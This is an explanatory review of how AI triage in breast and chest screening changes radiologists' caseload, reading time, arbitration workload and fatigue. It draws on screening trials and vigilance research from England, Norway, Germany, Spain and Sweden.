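# Reader fatigue and time per case when only difficult exams reach humans

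## What changes for the reader when software removes the easy cases?

Screening programmes examine people who have no symptoms, to find disease while it is still easy to treat. In breast screening the exam is a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. A trained specialist, called the reader, examines the images and decides whether the woman should come back for further tests. Most readers are radiologists, and pathologists do comparable work on tissue and cell samples. Nearly all screening exams are normal. Software can now identify a large share of the normal ones, and in some trials and proposals it clears them outright, so that humans read only the rest. Readers then have fewer but harder cases. Researchers disagree about whether this work is more or less tiring, and very few have measured it.

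### An ordinary session

The English breast screening programme shows what a reader's work is like before software removes the easy cases. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014) describes sessions of one or more batches, each containing 30 to 50 women's mammograms, which a reader typically goes through without a break. Readers average two women a minute, so a batch of 40 takes about twenty minutes. The programme recalls 40 of every 1,000 women screened and finds cancer in 7.8, so a batch of 40 includes, on average, one or two women who will be recalled for tests, and roughly one batch in three includes a cancer. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues call the work skilled and pressurised but "frequently intellectually nonchallenging".

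Double reading is standard in most organised European screening programmes. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms separately, and a third reader or a group settles disagreements. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) describes Norway's version, in which both radiologists score each breast from 1 (negative) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). A score of 2 or more from either one sends the exam to a consensus meeting. In 2024, 7.2% of exams went to consensus, the programme recalled 3.2% of the women, and 0.63% had a cancer that screening found. The median reading took 25 seconds. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) points out that a second reader catches some of what the first misses, but also doubles the human labour on exams that are overwhelmingly negative. Software that filters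 out easy cases is meant to reduce that labour.

### How to measure a reader

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader calls abnormal, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls normal. The recall rate is the share of all screened people whom the programme calls back. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* retrospectively analysed 13,896 exams, of which 1,254 were cancers, a far higher share than any clinic would see. The first reader's sensitivity was 68.6% and specificity was 97.6%. The sensitivity looks low partly because it counts interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds and may not have been visible at the time of the exam. If that reader screened 1,000 women, 7 of whom had cancer, the reader would flag about 5 of the 7 and about 24 of the 993 healthy women.

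A reader can raise sensitivity simply by calling more cases abnormal. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that grew up around problems of this kind, separates that willingness from actual skill. In its simplest form it treats each exam as giving the reader an impression of some strength, with the normal exams and the abnormal exams forming two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion is the strength of impression beyond which the reader says "abnormal". The formula for discrimination is

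d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the Norwegian reader that gives 0.48 + 1.98 = 2.46. Now suppose the same reader lowers the criterion until specificity drops to 95%. With d′ still at 2.46, sensitivity rises to about 79%. In the group of 1,000 women the reader now flags between 5 and 6 of the cancers and about 50 healthy women, twice as many as before, without seeing any better. So a higher detection rate under a filtered caseload is not enough to show that the readers are fresher or sharper. They may only have become readier to recall, which tends to happen when targets are more common (the prevalence effect).

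### Three arrangements that go by the name of triage

The most drastic filter removes exams from human reading altogether. A trial in Córdoba, Spain, ran this arrangement alongside standard double reading on the same 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024. Exams that the software scored as low-risk counted as normal, and radiologists double-read the rest with the software's support. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, according to the abstract on the French site cancer.fr. Cancer detection rose by 15% and recalls by nearly as much, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The share of recalled women who had cancer held steady. That share would normally have fallen if readers had only become more willing to recall women, so the software's prompts probably also helped them distinguish cancers from harmless findings, but the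 trial's design cannot separate the two effects.

In the United Kingdom, letting software report normal chest X-rays on its own is still a proposal. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, explain that British rules on medical radiation require a human to sign off every report, which makes autonomous reporting illegal for now. They also cite studies that tuned software to a sensitivity above 99% and got specificities between 28% and 67%. At those settings, between a third and almost three quarters of the normal films would still go to a human reader.

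A less drastic approach is to have one radiologist read the easier exams instead of two. Sweden's MASAI trial randomised more than 100,000 women, and in its software arm one radiologist read low-risk exams and two read high-risk exams, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* adds that intermediate-risk exams also went to a single reader. Because a human still reads every exam, this arrangement can save at most half of the readings. The GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, modelled two workflows of this type and estimated savings of 37% and 44%.

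The effect on the mix of cases is also milder. If software flags 100 exams in 1,000 for double reading, the department's total falls from 2,000 readings to 1,100, and the share spent on flagged exams rises from 10% to 18%. Replacing one of the two radiologists with software on every exam, the option Hovda and colleagues costed for Norway, halves the readings without changing the mix. But Roy, Sossavi and Molière warn in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* that a straight swap can shift work to arbitration.

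In hospital radiology, "triage" often means only reordering the reading list. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?* describes software that scans incoming studies for bleeding in the brain or clots in the lungs and moves those patients to the top. Radiologists still read the easy cases, but later.

The German PRAIM study falls between reordering exams and removing them. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report that the software tagged 56.7% of 461,818 exams as "normal" in the worklist. Radiologists still read the tagged exams. PRAIM therefore provides little evidence about how a reader feels after a morning without easy cases, but it allows a count of the cancers in the tagged and untagged exams.

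### What is left on the list

If software clears 600 exams from the same 1,000 women, 7 of whom have cancer, and misses no cancers, the remaining 400 exams contain all 7. Prevalence, the share of cases with the disease, rises two and a half times, from 0.7% to 1.75%, but 393 of the 400 women, about 98%, still have no cancer. A reader working through batches of 40 used to see a cancer about once every three or four batches and now sees about two every three batches. The other 39 or so exams in a typical batch are still normal, but they are the ones the software could not confidently classify as normal.

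Real data give similar results. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) applied Mirai, an open-source model that scores the risk of cancer within a year, to 114,229 past mammograms from one American centre and simulated different cut-offs. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* did a similar exercise on Norwegian exams. The table compares one cut-off from each paper with the PRAIM tags and the invented example. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

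| Source | Exams | Cleared, or tagged normal | Cancers among those | Prevalence before | Prevalence in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1,000 | 60% | 0 of 7 | 0.70% | 1.75% |
| Eisemann and colleagues | 461,818 | 56.7% | 45 of 2,881 | 0.62% | 1.42% |
| *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* | 99,489 | 55.4% | 15 of 688 | 0.69% | 1.52% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | 114,229 | 61.1% | 150 of 864 | 0.76% | 1.61% |

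The example generously assumes that the software misses nothing. The two European counts cover only cancers that screening found, whereas the American one includes every cancer diagnosed within twelve months. In the American data, the software cleared 150 cancers. Radiologists had also missed 57 of these in ordinary practice, but they had caught the other 93, which were 13% of all the cancers they caught, compared with roughly 2% in the European data. The software and the cut-off evidently have a large effect on how many cancers a filter discards, but much less effect on the make-up of the remaining list, which is more than 98% cancer-free in all three datasets.

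A difficult exam can still be normal. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) examined 120 mammograms that two different models had both placed in the top 5% for risk, from women who had no cancer diagnosis over six years of follow-up. In about 70% of them, the models had marked only calcifications, small specks of calcium that are common in healthy breasts and sometimes accompany cancer. Extremely dense breasts, where overlapping tissue can hide or imitate a tumour, made up 11% of this group and 3% of a comparison group with cancer.

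Two radiologists scored 93% of the exams they reviewed alongside the women's earlier mammograms as plainly negative. Of the exams they reviewed without earlier images, they scored 58% as plainly negative and most of the rest as "probably benign". Readers therefore settle many of these cases by comparing them with earlier mammograms, which is an extra step.

Abnormal cases can also be easy. A spiculated mass, a lump with spikes radiating from it, was the most common finding among the cancers and appeared in none of the cancer-free exams. However, Martiniussen and colleagues chose only cancer-free exams that both original readers had passed as negative, so these exams were harder for the software than for those readers. This matters for everything that follows, because the exams that are hard for software overlap with those that are hard for people but are not necessarily the same.

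### Fatigue and load

Fatigue has at least three meanings in this literature, and filtering out easy cases affects each one differently. Lack of sleep begins before the session, and no change to the worklist will cure it. Time on task builds up during the session, and attention declines after a long run of similar decisions whether or not the reader slept well. A radiologist opening the first case after a night on call is short of sleep but has spent no time on task. Eye strain comes from hours of focusing on a near screen.

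Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, criticize much of the research for using "fatigue" and "sleepiness" interchangeably. The instruments measure different things. In questionnaires such as the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, people rate how sleepy they are. In the Psychomotor Vigilance Task, they press a button at each signal, and researchers count the lapses. To assess visual fatigue, researchers measure accommodation (how well the lens refocuses between near and far) and vergence (how well the two eyes turn together to hold a single image). *Error and discrepancy in radiology* distinguishes visual fatigue from decision fatigue, in which people rely more on mental shortcuts after prolonged decision-making. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton found very little work connecting any of these scores to missed disease, so a study showing that readers are more tired does not by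 itself show that they perform worse.

Cognitive load is the mental effort that one case demands while it is on the screen. It can drop as soon as the reader closes the case, whereas fatigue carries over to the next one. Pupil size gives a rough physical measure of load. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, a review of research on image perception, cites an experiment in which breast pathologists' pupils were generally wider on the slides they found harder. A low load does not always keep a reader fresh. Radar operators, who spent most of their watch looking for targets that rarely appeared, got worse at spotting them as the watch went on. Ordinary screening is similar, with a light load over a long period. Removing the easy cases shortens that period but raises the average load per case, and it is hard to say in advance which change matters more for fatigue.

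### Relief or unbroken effort

Some predict that readers will be better off with fewer cases, less screen time and no monotony. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* suggests that reading mostly normal exams may itself cause misses, because readers who expect to find nothing stop looking too early. Bernstein and colleagues think readers may find more of the cancers on a filtered list, since they read fewer cases, see cancer more often and know that software has selected these exams. For the same reasons, they also expect more needless recalls. In their main scenario, they assume for illustration that readers catch 30% of the cancers they would otherwise have missed.

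The opposite prediction is that removing easy cases will leave readers worse off, because a normal exam that takes a few seconds is a small rest between harder ones. Nash and colleagues expect the remaining chest X-rays to bring more diagnostic load, more fatigue and a greater risk of error. They also worry that readers who rarely see a plainly normal film will lose their sense of what normal looks like. *Radiologist burnout* similarly argues that the high volume of normal studies in mammography lets radiologists recalibrate. These arguments rest on experience, not on measurements of anyone reading a filtered caseload. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton had already forecast in 2019 that removing the straightforward normals would make the average case harder and might increase fatigue, but would also raise prevalence and with it sensitivity.

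The two sides disagree partly because they make different assumptions about what stays the same. The optimistic prediction assumes the same number of women are screened, so a reader who had 1,000 exams now has 400 and finishes early. The pessimistic prediction assumes the reader works the same hours. If a department short of radiologists fills the freed time with more exams, a batch of 40 still includes about 39 women without cancer, but the reader can clear few of them at a glance, and the batch takes longer than twenty minutes.

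## How much reading time does removing the easy cases save?

Easy exams take less time to read than hard ones, so software that clears 60% of the exams saves less than 60% of the reading time. How much less depends on how quickly readers read the easy ones. The German PRAIM study allows an estimate, because its radiologists still read the exams the software tagged normal.

### From exams to minutes

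Eisemann and colleagues recorded a median reading time of 16 seconds for exams tagged normal and 30 seconds for exams the software left unclassified. The software rated another 1.5% of exams highly suspicious, and these took a median of 99 seconds. If a radiologist passed one of them as normal, an alert called the safety net marked the suspicious spot and prompted a second look, so the 99 seconds probably includes some time spent on second looks.

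The software tagged 56.7% of exams. Mean reading time was 39 seconds for the tagged exams and 67 seconds for the others. At those rates, a radiologist reading 1,000 exams would spend 6.1 hours on the 567 tagged ones and 8.1 hours on the other 433. If the software cleared the tagged exams, the reader would save 6.1 of the 14.2 hours, or 43%. The mean time per case would rise from about 51 seconds to 67, because the remaining exams take longer on average.

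The same sum works for any filter. If the software clears a share p of the exams, and those exams take r times as long as the rest on average, the share of reading time saved is

pr / (pr + 1 − p).

When easy and hard exams take equally long, r is 1 and the saving equals p. In PRAIM, r was 39/67, or 0.58. If the tagged exams had taken only a quarter as long as the others, removing the same 56.7% of exams would have saved 25% of the reading time.

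Eisemann and colleagues also report that radiologists spent "43% less time" on the average tagged exam than on the average untagged one (the rounded means give 42%). This matches the 43% saving worked out above only by coincidence. If the software had tagged only 10% of exams and reading speeds had stayed the same, the average tagged exam would still have taken about 42% less time, but removing all the tagged exams would have saved only 6% of total reading time.

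The estimate of 43% could easily be off by several points. The timings come only from readings in the software's own viewer, where 59.4% of exams carried the tag, and with that share the saving would be 46%. Interruptions shift the estimate in the opposite direction. In the Norwegian data of Hovda and colleagues, 0.6% of readings lasted more than ten minutes, presumably because the radiologist was interrupted or forgot to log out. Excluding those readings lowered the mean from 48 seconds to 41 and left the median at 25, so they accounted for roughly 15% of all recorded time.

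An interruption such as a phone call adds as much time to an easy exam as to a hard one. In PRAIM, the mean time for tagged exams was more than twice the median, so interruptions may well have inflated the mean. If they added 15 seconds to both means, for example, the actual reading times were 24 seconds for tagged exams and 52 for the rest, and clearing the tagged exams would save 38% of reading time.

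### The effect of seeing the score

PRAIM's radiologists could see the tag in the worklist before they opened an exam. The viewer also had a tab that showed only the normal-tagged exams in sequence, for faster reading. Some radiologists read those exams first and then switched to other software for the rest, partly because the new viewer initially lacked a tool for enlarging all four images together. The 16 seconds may therefore partly reflect trust in the tag and the practice of reading normal-tagged exams in a row, as well as how easy the exams were. Eisemann and colleagues had no technical way to time the control group, so they cannot separate these effects with their data.

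An earlier study of chest X-rays partly answers this question. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, Shin, Han and colleagues (2023) timed 11 radiologists at a South Korean hospital as they read 18,680 films from their ordinary caseload. They measured the time from opening each film to transcribing the report. Software scored every film for abnormality from 0 to 100, and the radiologists could see the results for two months but not for another two.

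When the results were hidden, films scoring below 15 took 13.1 seconds on average and the others took 18.4, so readers finished easy films faster even without a label. When the results were visible, the low-scoring films took only 10.8 seconds, while the others took about the same time as before, 18.6. Reading time rose by 0.06 seconds for each point of the score when readers could not see it and by 0.09 when they could. A film scoring 80 therefore took about 4.5 seconds longer than one scoring 10 in the months when scores were hidden, and about 6 seconds longer when they were visible.

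Low-scoring films made up 55.5% of the total in the months when the score was hidden. By the formula above, clearing them would save 47% of the reading time at the speeds measured with the score hidden and 42% at the speeds measured with it visible. The second figure is lower because seeing the score had already saved readers some of the time. If the same pattern holds for mammograms, a department that has never used such software would save somewhat more than 43% of its reading time by clearing the exams that PRAIM's software tagged.

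Shin and colleagues excluded every reading longer than 51 seconds, 12% of the total, which probably removed more hard films than easy ones. Low-scoring films made up 62.6% of the readings when the scores were visible, up from 55.5%. One explanation they offer is that participants picked the easy films from the list. If so, colleagues outside the study got a harder caseload without any formal filter.

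Laboratory work also suggests that radiologists read faster when the software gives an exam a low score. *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time* (van Winkel, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2021) reports a test in which 18 radiologists read 240 exams with and without the software. The exams were tomosynthesis, which images the breast in thin layers, and 65 of the women had cancer, a much higher share than in ordinary screening. With the software, mean reading time fell from 41 seconds to 36, and the largest drop, about 30%, was on the exams with the lowest scores. The effect varied widely between readers, with one becoming 42% faster and another 38% slower.

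In Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* found that AI saved radiologists 18 seconds per mammogram on non-malignant cases and 11 seconds on malignant ones. But Shin and colleagues cite a study of a health-screening group in which readers took longer to read normal chest films when they had the software's results.

### What the workload figures count

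Reports on screening software often give a percentage reduction in "workload", which usually means the number of exams or readings. Eisemann and colleagues modelled a version of PRAIM in which the tagged exams never reached a radiologist, and reported a 56.7% reduction in workload, which is the share of exams removed. The reading times in their study imply that radiologists would save less time than that, about 43%.

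The 63.6% from the Córdoba trial, known as AITIC, requires the same caution. Allegretto reports that radiologists did not read about two-thirds of exams, so the figure is evidently a share of exams, not of reading time. The reduction was 62.1% for ordinary mammograms and 65.5% for tomosynthesis, which takes longer to read, but the overall figure counts every exam equally. If the cleared exams in Córdoba were quicker than the rest by the same ratio as in Germany, removing them saved about half of the reading time, and the average remaining exam took 36% longer than the average exam did before. Timings from AITIC's readers would be better evidence than this extrapolation, because AITIC is the only trial here in which radiologists actually read a filtered caseload.

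The Swedish MASAI trial removed only second readings. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) defined workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* as the number of readings and consensus meetings. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the software group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. The number of consensus meetings was similar in the software and control groups, at 2,023 and 1,958 respectively.

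In this design, the number of readings is a fairly good guide to reading time. The software sent only 7.2% of exams to two readers as high-risk, so the eliminated readings came from more than nine-tenths of the list and were close to typical in length. Even if a high-risk exam took twice as long as any other, the saving in time would be only about three percentage points below the saving in readings.

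The new procedure may still have changed how long each reading took. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, which probably made them quicker on low-risk exams. On intermediate- and high-risk exams, they had to finish their own reading and then switch on the software's marks, which added a step.

Fewer readings did not make screening less accurate. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) followed the same women for two years and found that sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

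### Arbitration takes back part of the saving

Software that replaces one of two readers also creates more disagreements that people have to settle. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated this arrangement with Google's software on past mammograms from 115,973 women in five NHS screening services. They report a 32.1% reduction in reader time, but they based it on a count of "equivalent reads" and did not time anyone.

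In the simulation, ordinary readings fell by 46.4%, from 249,916 to 133,943. The cut was less than half because exams that the software could not process still needed two people. Arbitration readings rose by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Kelly and colleagues counted each arbitration as five ordinary readings, based on a 2005 British study that put an arbitration at 132 seconds and a single reading at 25. With this weighting, the workload fell from the equivalent of 288,616 ordinary readings (249,916 + 5 × 7,740) to 195,983 (133,943 + 5 × 12,408).

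The result depends heavily on that factor of five. For Norway, Hovda and colleagues allowed one minute for an ordinary reading, but five minutes and an average of 2.5 radiologists for each consensus case, which therefore takes 12.5 times as much radiologist time. With that ratio, the NHS saving drops from 32% to 17%. Even with the factor of five, arbitration of disputed cases grows from 13% to 32% of the readers' time, although a human still reads every exam.

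In a companion study, real readers carried out the arbitration. For *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) recruited 22 readers to work in pairs through 8,732 cases from two London centres. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements and by 22% at the one that also arbitrates every agreed recall. Warren and colleagues estimate that reading time fell by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second, again assuming that an arbitration takes as long as five readings. However, applying that weighting to their published counts of readings and arbitrations gives savings of about 33% and 34%, close to the result from Kelly and colleagues.

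An earlier evaluation, *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, gives a saving of 44.8% if arbitration takes no longer than an ordinary reading and 30.0% if it takes four times as long. The saving also depends on the number of arbiters. In the main workflow of the GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the saving in human reads was 31% with one arbiter, 25% with two and 19% with three.

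Extra reviews can be quick. In the live part of GEMINI, readers reviewed 1,345 exams that the software had flagged for recall but ordinary double reading had passed. They finished 63% of these within 30 seconds and recalled fewer than 1% of that group. Only 16 took more than two minutes, and they recalled five of those. Readers can quickly dismiss many exams that software flags, often because an earlier mammogram shows the same feature. The GEMINI investigators note that their simulations assume a change in workload has no effect on readers' performance, which contradicts the argument about fatigue.

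The table sets the main figures side by side. None of them comes from timing the same department before and after a change.

| Source | What the software does | Reported cut | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisemann and colleagues, modelled scenario | Clears exams tagged normal | 56.7% | Exams |
| Allegretto, on AITIC | Clears low-risk exams | 63.6% | Apparently exams |
| Hernström and colleagues, on MASAI | Leaves one reader on low- and intermediate-risk exams | 44.2% | Readings |
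| Kelly and colleagues | Replaces the second reader | 32.1% | Readings, with each arbitration counted as five |
| Hovda and colleagues | Replaces one reader on every exam | 50% | Readings, at an assumed one minute each |

### Reading is a small part of the job

Even a large cut in reading time can save only a small part of a radiologist's working week. Hovda and colleagues collected staffing figures from all 16 Norwegian breast centres, which had 70.7 full-time posts in 2024. Reading 247,122 screening exams twice took 6.5 person-years, or 9% of the radiologists' total work. Replacing one of the two readers with software would save half of that, about 3.3 person-years.

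Hovda and colleagues allowed one minute per reading to avoid underestimating the work. At their measured mean of 41 seconds, the reading would take about 4.5 person-years and the saving would be about 2.2.

A rise in recalls can easily use up the time saved on reading. Each recalled woman takes about an hour of a radiologist's time, as much as 60 readings at a minute each. At Norway's recall rate of 3.2%, recalls take 6.2 person-years. At 5.5%, they would take 10.8, and the extra 4.6 person-years would exceed the 3.3 saved on reading. On the same assumptions, the saving would disappear at a recall rate of about 4.9%.

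A jump to 5.5% would be far larger than the changes in the trials. In MASAI, the software group had 83 more recalls and 48,444 fewer readings. At an hour per recall and 41 seconds per reading, the extra recalls used up about 15% of the time saved. In AITIC, the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, according to Allegretto. That is seven more recalls per 1,000 women, which would take seven hours at the Norwegian rate. The 1,272 readings avoided per 1,000 women would save just under 14 hours at 39 seconds each, the time for a tagged exam in Germany. The extra recalls could therefore take up about half of the time saved, although some of them found cancers.

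Clearing exams automatically can also prevent recalls, because radiologists recall women only after reading their exams. In PRAIM, radiologists recalled 3,067 women whose exams carried the normal tag, including the 45 who had cancer. If each recall took an hour, those recalls would have taken more than half as much time as reading all the tagged exams twice. When Eisemann and colleagues modelled automatic clearing, the recall rate was 15% lower than in the control group, and the consensus rate was 19% lower. A filter could therefore save more work than the reading time alone suggests, but it would miss the cancers that radiologists found among the tagged exams.

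A full-time breast radiologist in Norway spends an average of just over three hours a week reading screening exams, assuming a generous one minute per reading. A filter with the German proportions would save about 80 minutes of that, unless the department filled the time with more exams. The remaining exams would still take nearly two hours a week, and each would take, on average, almost a third longer than exams do now.

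## Does accuracy fall as a reading session gets longer?

A reader with a filtered list spends fewer hours on screening but more time on each exam. Fewer hours will protect accuracy only if accuracy falls during long sessions. Psychologists have assumed since the Second World War that it does.

The assumption that accuracy falls during a long session comes from work with radar. In 1944 the Royal Air Force reported that operators searching for submarines began to miss more of them after about 30 minutes, and operators searching for aircraft after about 45. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* that the report was brief and did not give the number of operators. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory by having air force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report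 each time it jumped two positions instead of one. They missed more double jumps after the first half hour, and Mackworth recommended limiting such work to 30 minutes.

Researchers call this fall in detections the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces curves from three laboratories in which observers caught between two-thirds and 85% of the signals at the start of a watch, and between half and three-quarters at the end. Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement, but urging the observers to pay attention made no difference.

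### Overload or underload

One explanation is that judging event after event without a pause uses up mental resources faster than the observer can restore them. If so, performance should decline sooner on more demanding tasks. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies by See and colleagues did find larger losses of discrimination on such tasks.

The rival explanation, underload, is that the task is so dull that observers start thinking about something else and miss signals. Mackworth's telephone call fits this explanation better, since answering the phone gives a tired observer little rest. A half-hour break could help under either explanation.

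The decline should come sooner on a filtered list if depletion causes it, and later if underload does. The 2025 review concludes that no single theory explains all the findings and that several causes often operate at once.

Observers may also detect fewer targets because they have adopted a stricter criterion for reporting them, even if their discrimination (d′) hasn't changed. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the effect of time on task to such a change in criterion in 1963, but in the same year Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor measured a loss of d′.

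The dispute has lasted partly because observers in many laboratory tasks raise hardly any false alarms. These cannot fall much further, so a stricter criterion mainly reduces correct detections, which looks like a loss of sensitivity (d′). Mammography readers flag several healthy women in every hundred, so their data are better suited to distinguishing a stricter criterion from a loss of sensitivity.

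### Reversing the second reader's order

The English CO-OPS trial tested whether having the second reader go through each batch in reverse order could offset the decline in performance during a session. Both readers normally use the same order, so any drop in attention towards the end affects the same women's exams. In the trial's protocol, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reasoned that with opposite orders, the two readers would perform best on different women's exams. They expected the readers to disagree more often as a result, and arbitration to pick up some cancers that both would otherwise have missed.

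*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports results for 1,194,147 women at 46 centres. The 360 readers included almost as many specially trained radiographers and breast clinicians as radiologists. Software randomised each of about 37,700 batches to one of four combinations of forward and reverse order for its two readers, so a reader going backwards could not tell whether the other reader had done the same.

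Reversing the order had no detectable effect. Screening found cancer in 0.88% of the women whose readers worked in opposite orders and in 0.87% of those whose readers used the same order. Recall rates were 4.14% and 4.17%, and the readers disagreed on 3.43% and 3.48% of exams. The investigators planned the trial to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the difference was one extra cancer per 2,500 women, so a benefit that large is unlikely.

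At most centres the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, which might have hidden an effect. But at the 16 centres whose systems concealed it, the detection rates were again 0.88% and 0.87%.

The most likely reason for the null result is that there was little decline to correct. A first reader's odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same at the 40th case as at the first (odds ratio 0.99). The recall rate fell, however, from 6.4% at the first case to 4.6% at the 40th. There were signs of this drop in an earlier pilot study of seven readers at one centre. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) found more recalls in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten.

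However, the trial's batches were short. The median batch covered 35 women and would usually take less than half an hour to read, while the decrement seen in the laboratory usually takes 25 to 35 minutes to develop fully. Many readers went straight from one batch to the next, and the trial software recorded the time of every decision, so researchers could use the same data to study much longer sessions.

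### Two hundred cases without a break

For the 2024 analysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues joined consecutive batches into sessions. A session ended when the reader entered no decision for at least 20 minutes. They studied the first reader's decisions on 1,069,566 women, up to the 200th case of each session. By then they had three years of follow-up, so they could count 2,046 cancers found through symptoms as well as the 8,761 found by screening.

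Sensitivity did not change significantly over the 200 cases. The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.99% at the 40th case, 3.69% at the 100th and 3.24% at the 200th. Mean time per case fell from 73.7 seconds to 55.1. Half of that reduction came within the first 20 cases, which looks more like readers warming up than growing careless.

Breaks partly reversed the change. Readers began the first session of the day with a recall rate of about 5%, and their specificity was lower after a night away than after a break of less than an hour. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues calculated that, in a programme screening two million women a year, the difference between recall rates of 4.66% and 3.24% would amount to 28,400 recalls. The real number would probably be smaller, because these rates reflect one reader's recommendations, some of which arbitration would overturn.

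The pattern could have arisen without any change in the readers, for instance if the women at the front of a list differed from those at the back. The trial's design tests this well, because many readers went through their batches in reverse. Recall rates and reading times fell as the session went on, whichever order the readers used.

The same decline appeared when the investigators looked only at sessions above a given length, which suggests that it did not arise because only fast readers with low recall rates work through long sessions. The main analysis left out 52,886 exams that the first reader had taken out of order, as might happen when readers put difficult exams aside for later. Including such exams did not change the results.

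The finding on sensitivity is less certain than the one on recalls. In the supplement to the 2024 paper, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that the fitted detection rate fell by 9%, from 7.1 cancers per 1,000 women at the start of a session to 6.4 at the 200th case. Their confidence interval, extended to the 200th case, runs from a 20% fall in the odds of detection to a 3% rise, so chance could explain the decline.

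The result also depends on what counts as a break. Detection rises slightly over the session if a break is defined as ten minutes without a decision, but falls by 4% if it is defined as an hour. The English data therefore rule out a decline as steep as the worst found in laboratory studies, but they don't rule out a shallow one.

### A small decline in Norway

In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) found that accuracy fell slightly over a reading session in Norway. They analysed 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists between 2012 and 2018, and treated any gap of 15 minutes or more as the end of a batch. They counted a reading as positive if it sent the exam to a consensus meeting, whether or not the programme then recalled the woman.

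The table gives fitted values, with the start taken as the second case of a session in England and the tenth exam of a batch in Norway.

| Measure | Start | 100th case | 200th case | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, recall rate | 4.66% | 3.69% | 3.24% | −30% |
| England, cancers detected per 1,000 | 7.1 | 6.8 | 6.4 | −9%, not significant |
| Norway, false alarms | 5.4% | 4.6% | 3.9% | −28% |
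| Norway, cancers flagged per 1,000 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.6 | −10% |

The Norwegian radiologists also sped up, with a median reading time of 35 seconds at the tenth exam, 27 at the 60th and 23 at the 150th. Sensitivity fell from 88.6% at the tenth exam to 84.8% at the 200th. These percentages overstate sensitivity because Backmann and colleagues counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged the exam, which leaves out cancers that both radiologists missed.

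The order of the exams may explain part of the decline. Radiologists flagged 7.2 cancers per 1,000 exams among the first three in a batch, compared with 3.8 per 1,000 after the 66th. Backmann and colleagues suspect that radiographers or first readers sometimes alerted the next radiologist to a suspicious exam, and that the radiologist then opened that exam first. Their models exclude the first three exams of each batch.

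But moving the obvious cancers to the front leaves the subtler ones for later, and readers would miss more of those even if they weren't tired. Norwegian radiologists can sort their own lists, and nobody randomly reversed the order to test for this effect.

### A stricter criterion

In both countries, readers raised far fewer false alarms late in a session, and the fitted number of cancers they detected fell by roughly a tenth. Readers would produce this pattern if they required more evidence before flagging an exam. They would stop flagging many healthy women with doubtful exams but miss only a few more cancers, because most of the cancers they flag show more than the minimum evidence.

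The Norwegian figures fit this explanation closely. Between the tenth exam and the 200th, d′ barely changed, from 2.83 to 2.80, while specificity rose from 94.8% to 96.2%. The radiologists told cancers from healthy breasts almost as well at the end as at the beginning, and nearly all of the lost sensitivity was traded for fewer false alarms.

A similar calculation is possible for England. First readers detected about 73% of cancers found at screening or in the following three years. Their false alarms fell from about 4.0% of healthy women at the start of a session to about 2.6% at the 200th case. If d′ stayed fixed, a stricter criterion that cut false alarms by that much would lower sensitivity from 73% to about 66%, a relative fall of 9%, which is the same as the fall in the fitted detection rate. The English detection rate is so uncertain that the close match is partly luck, but it means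 that the two studies need not conflict.

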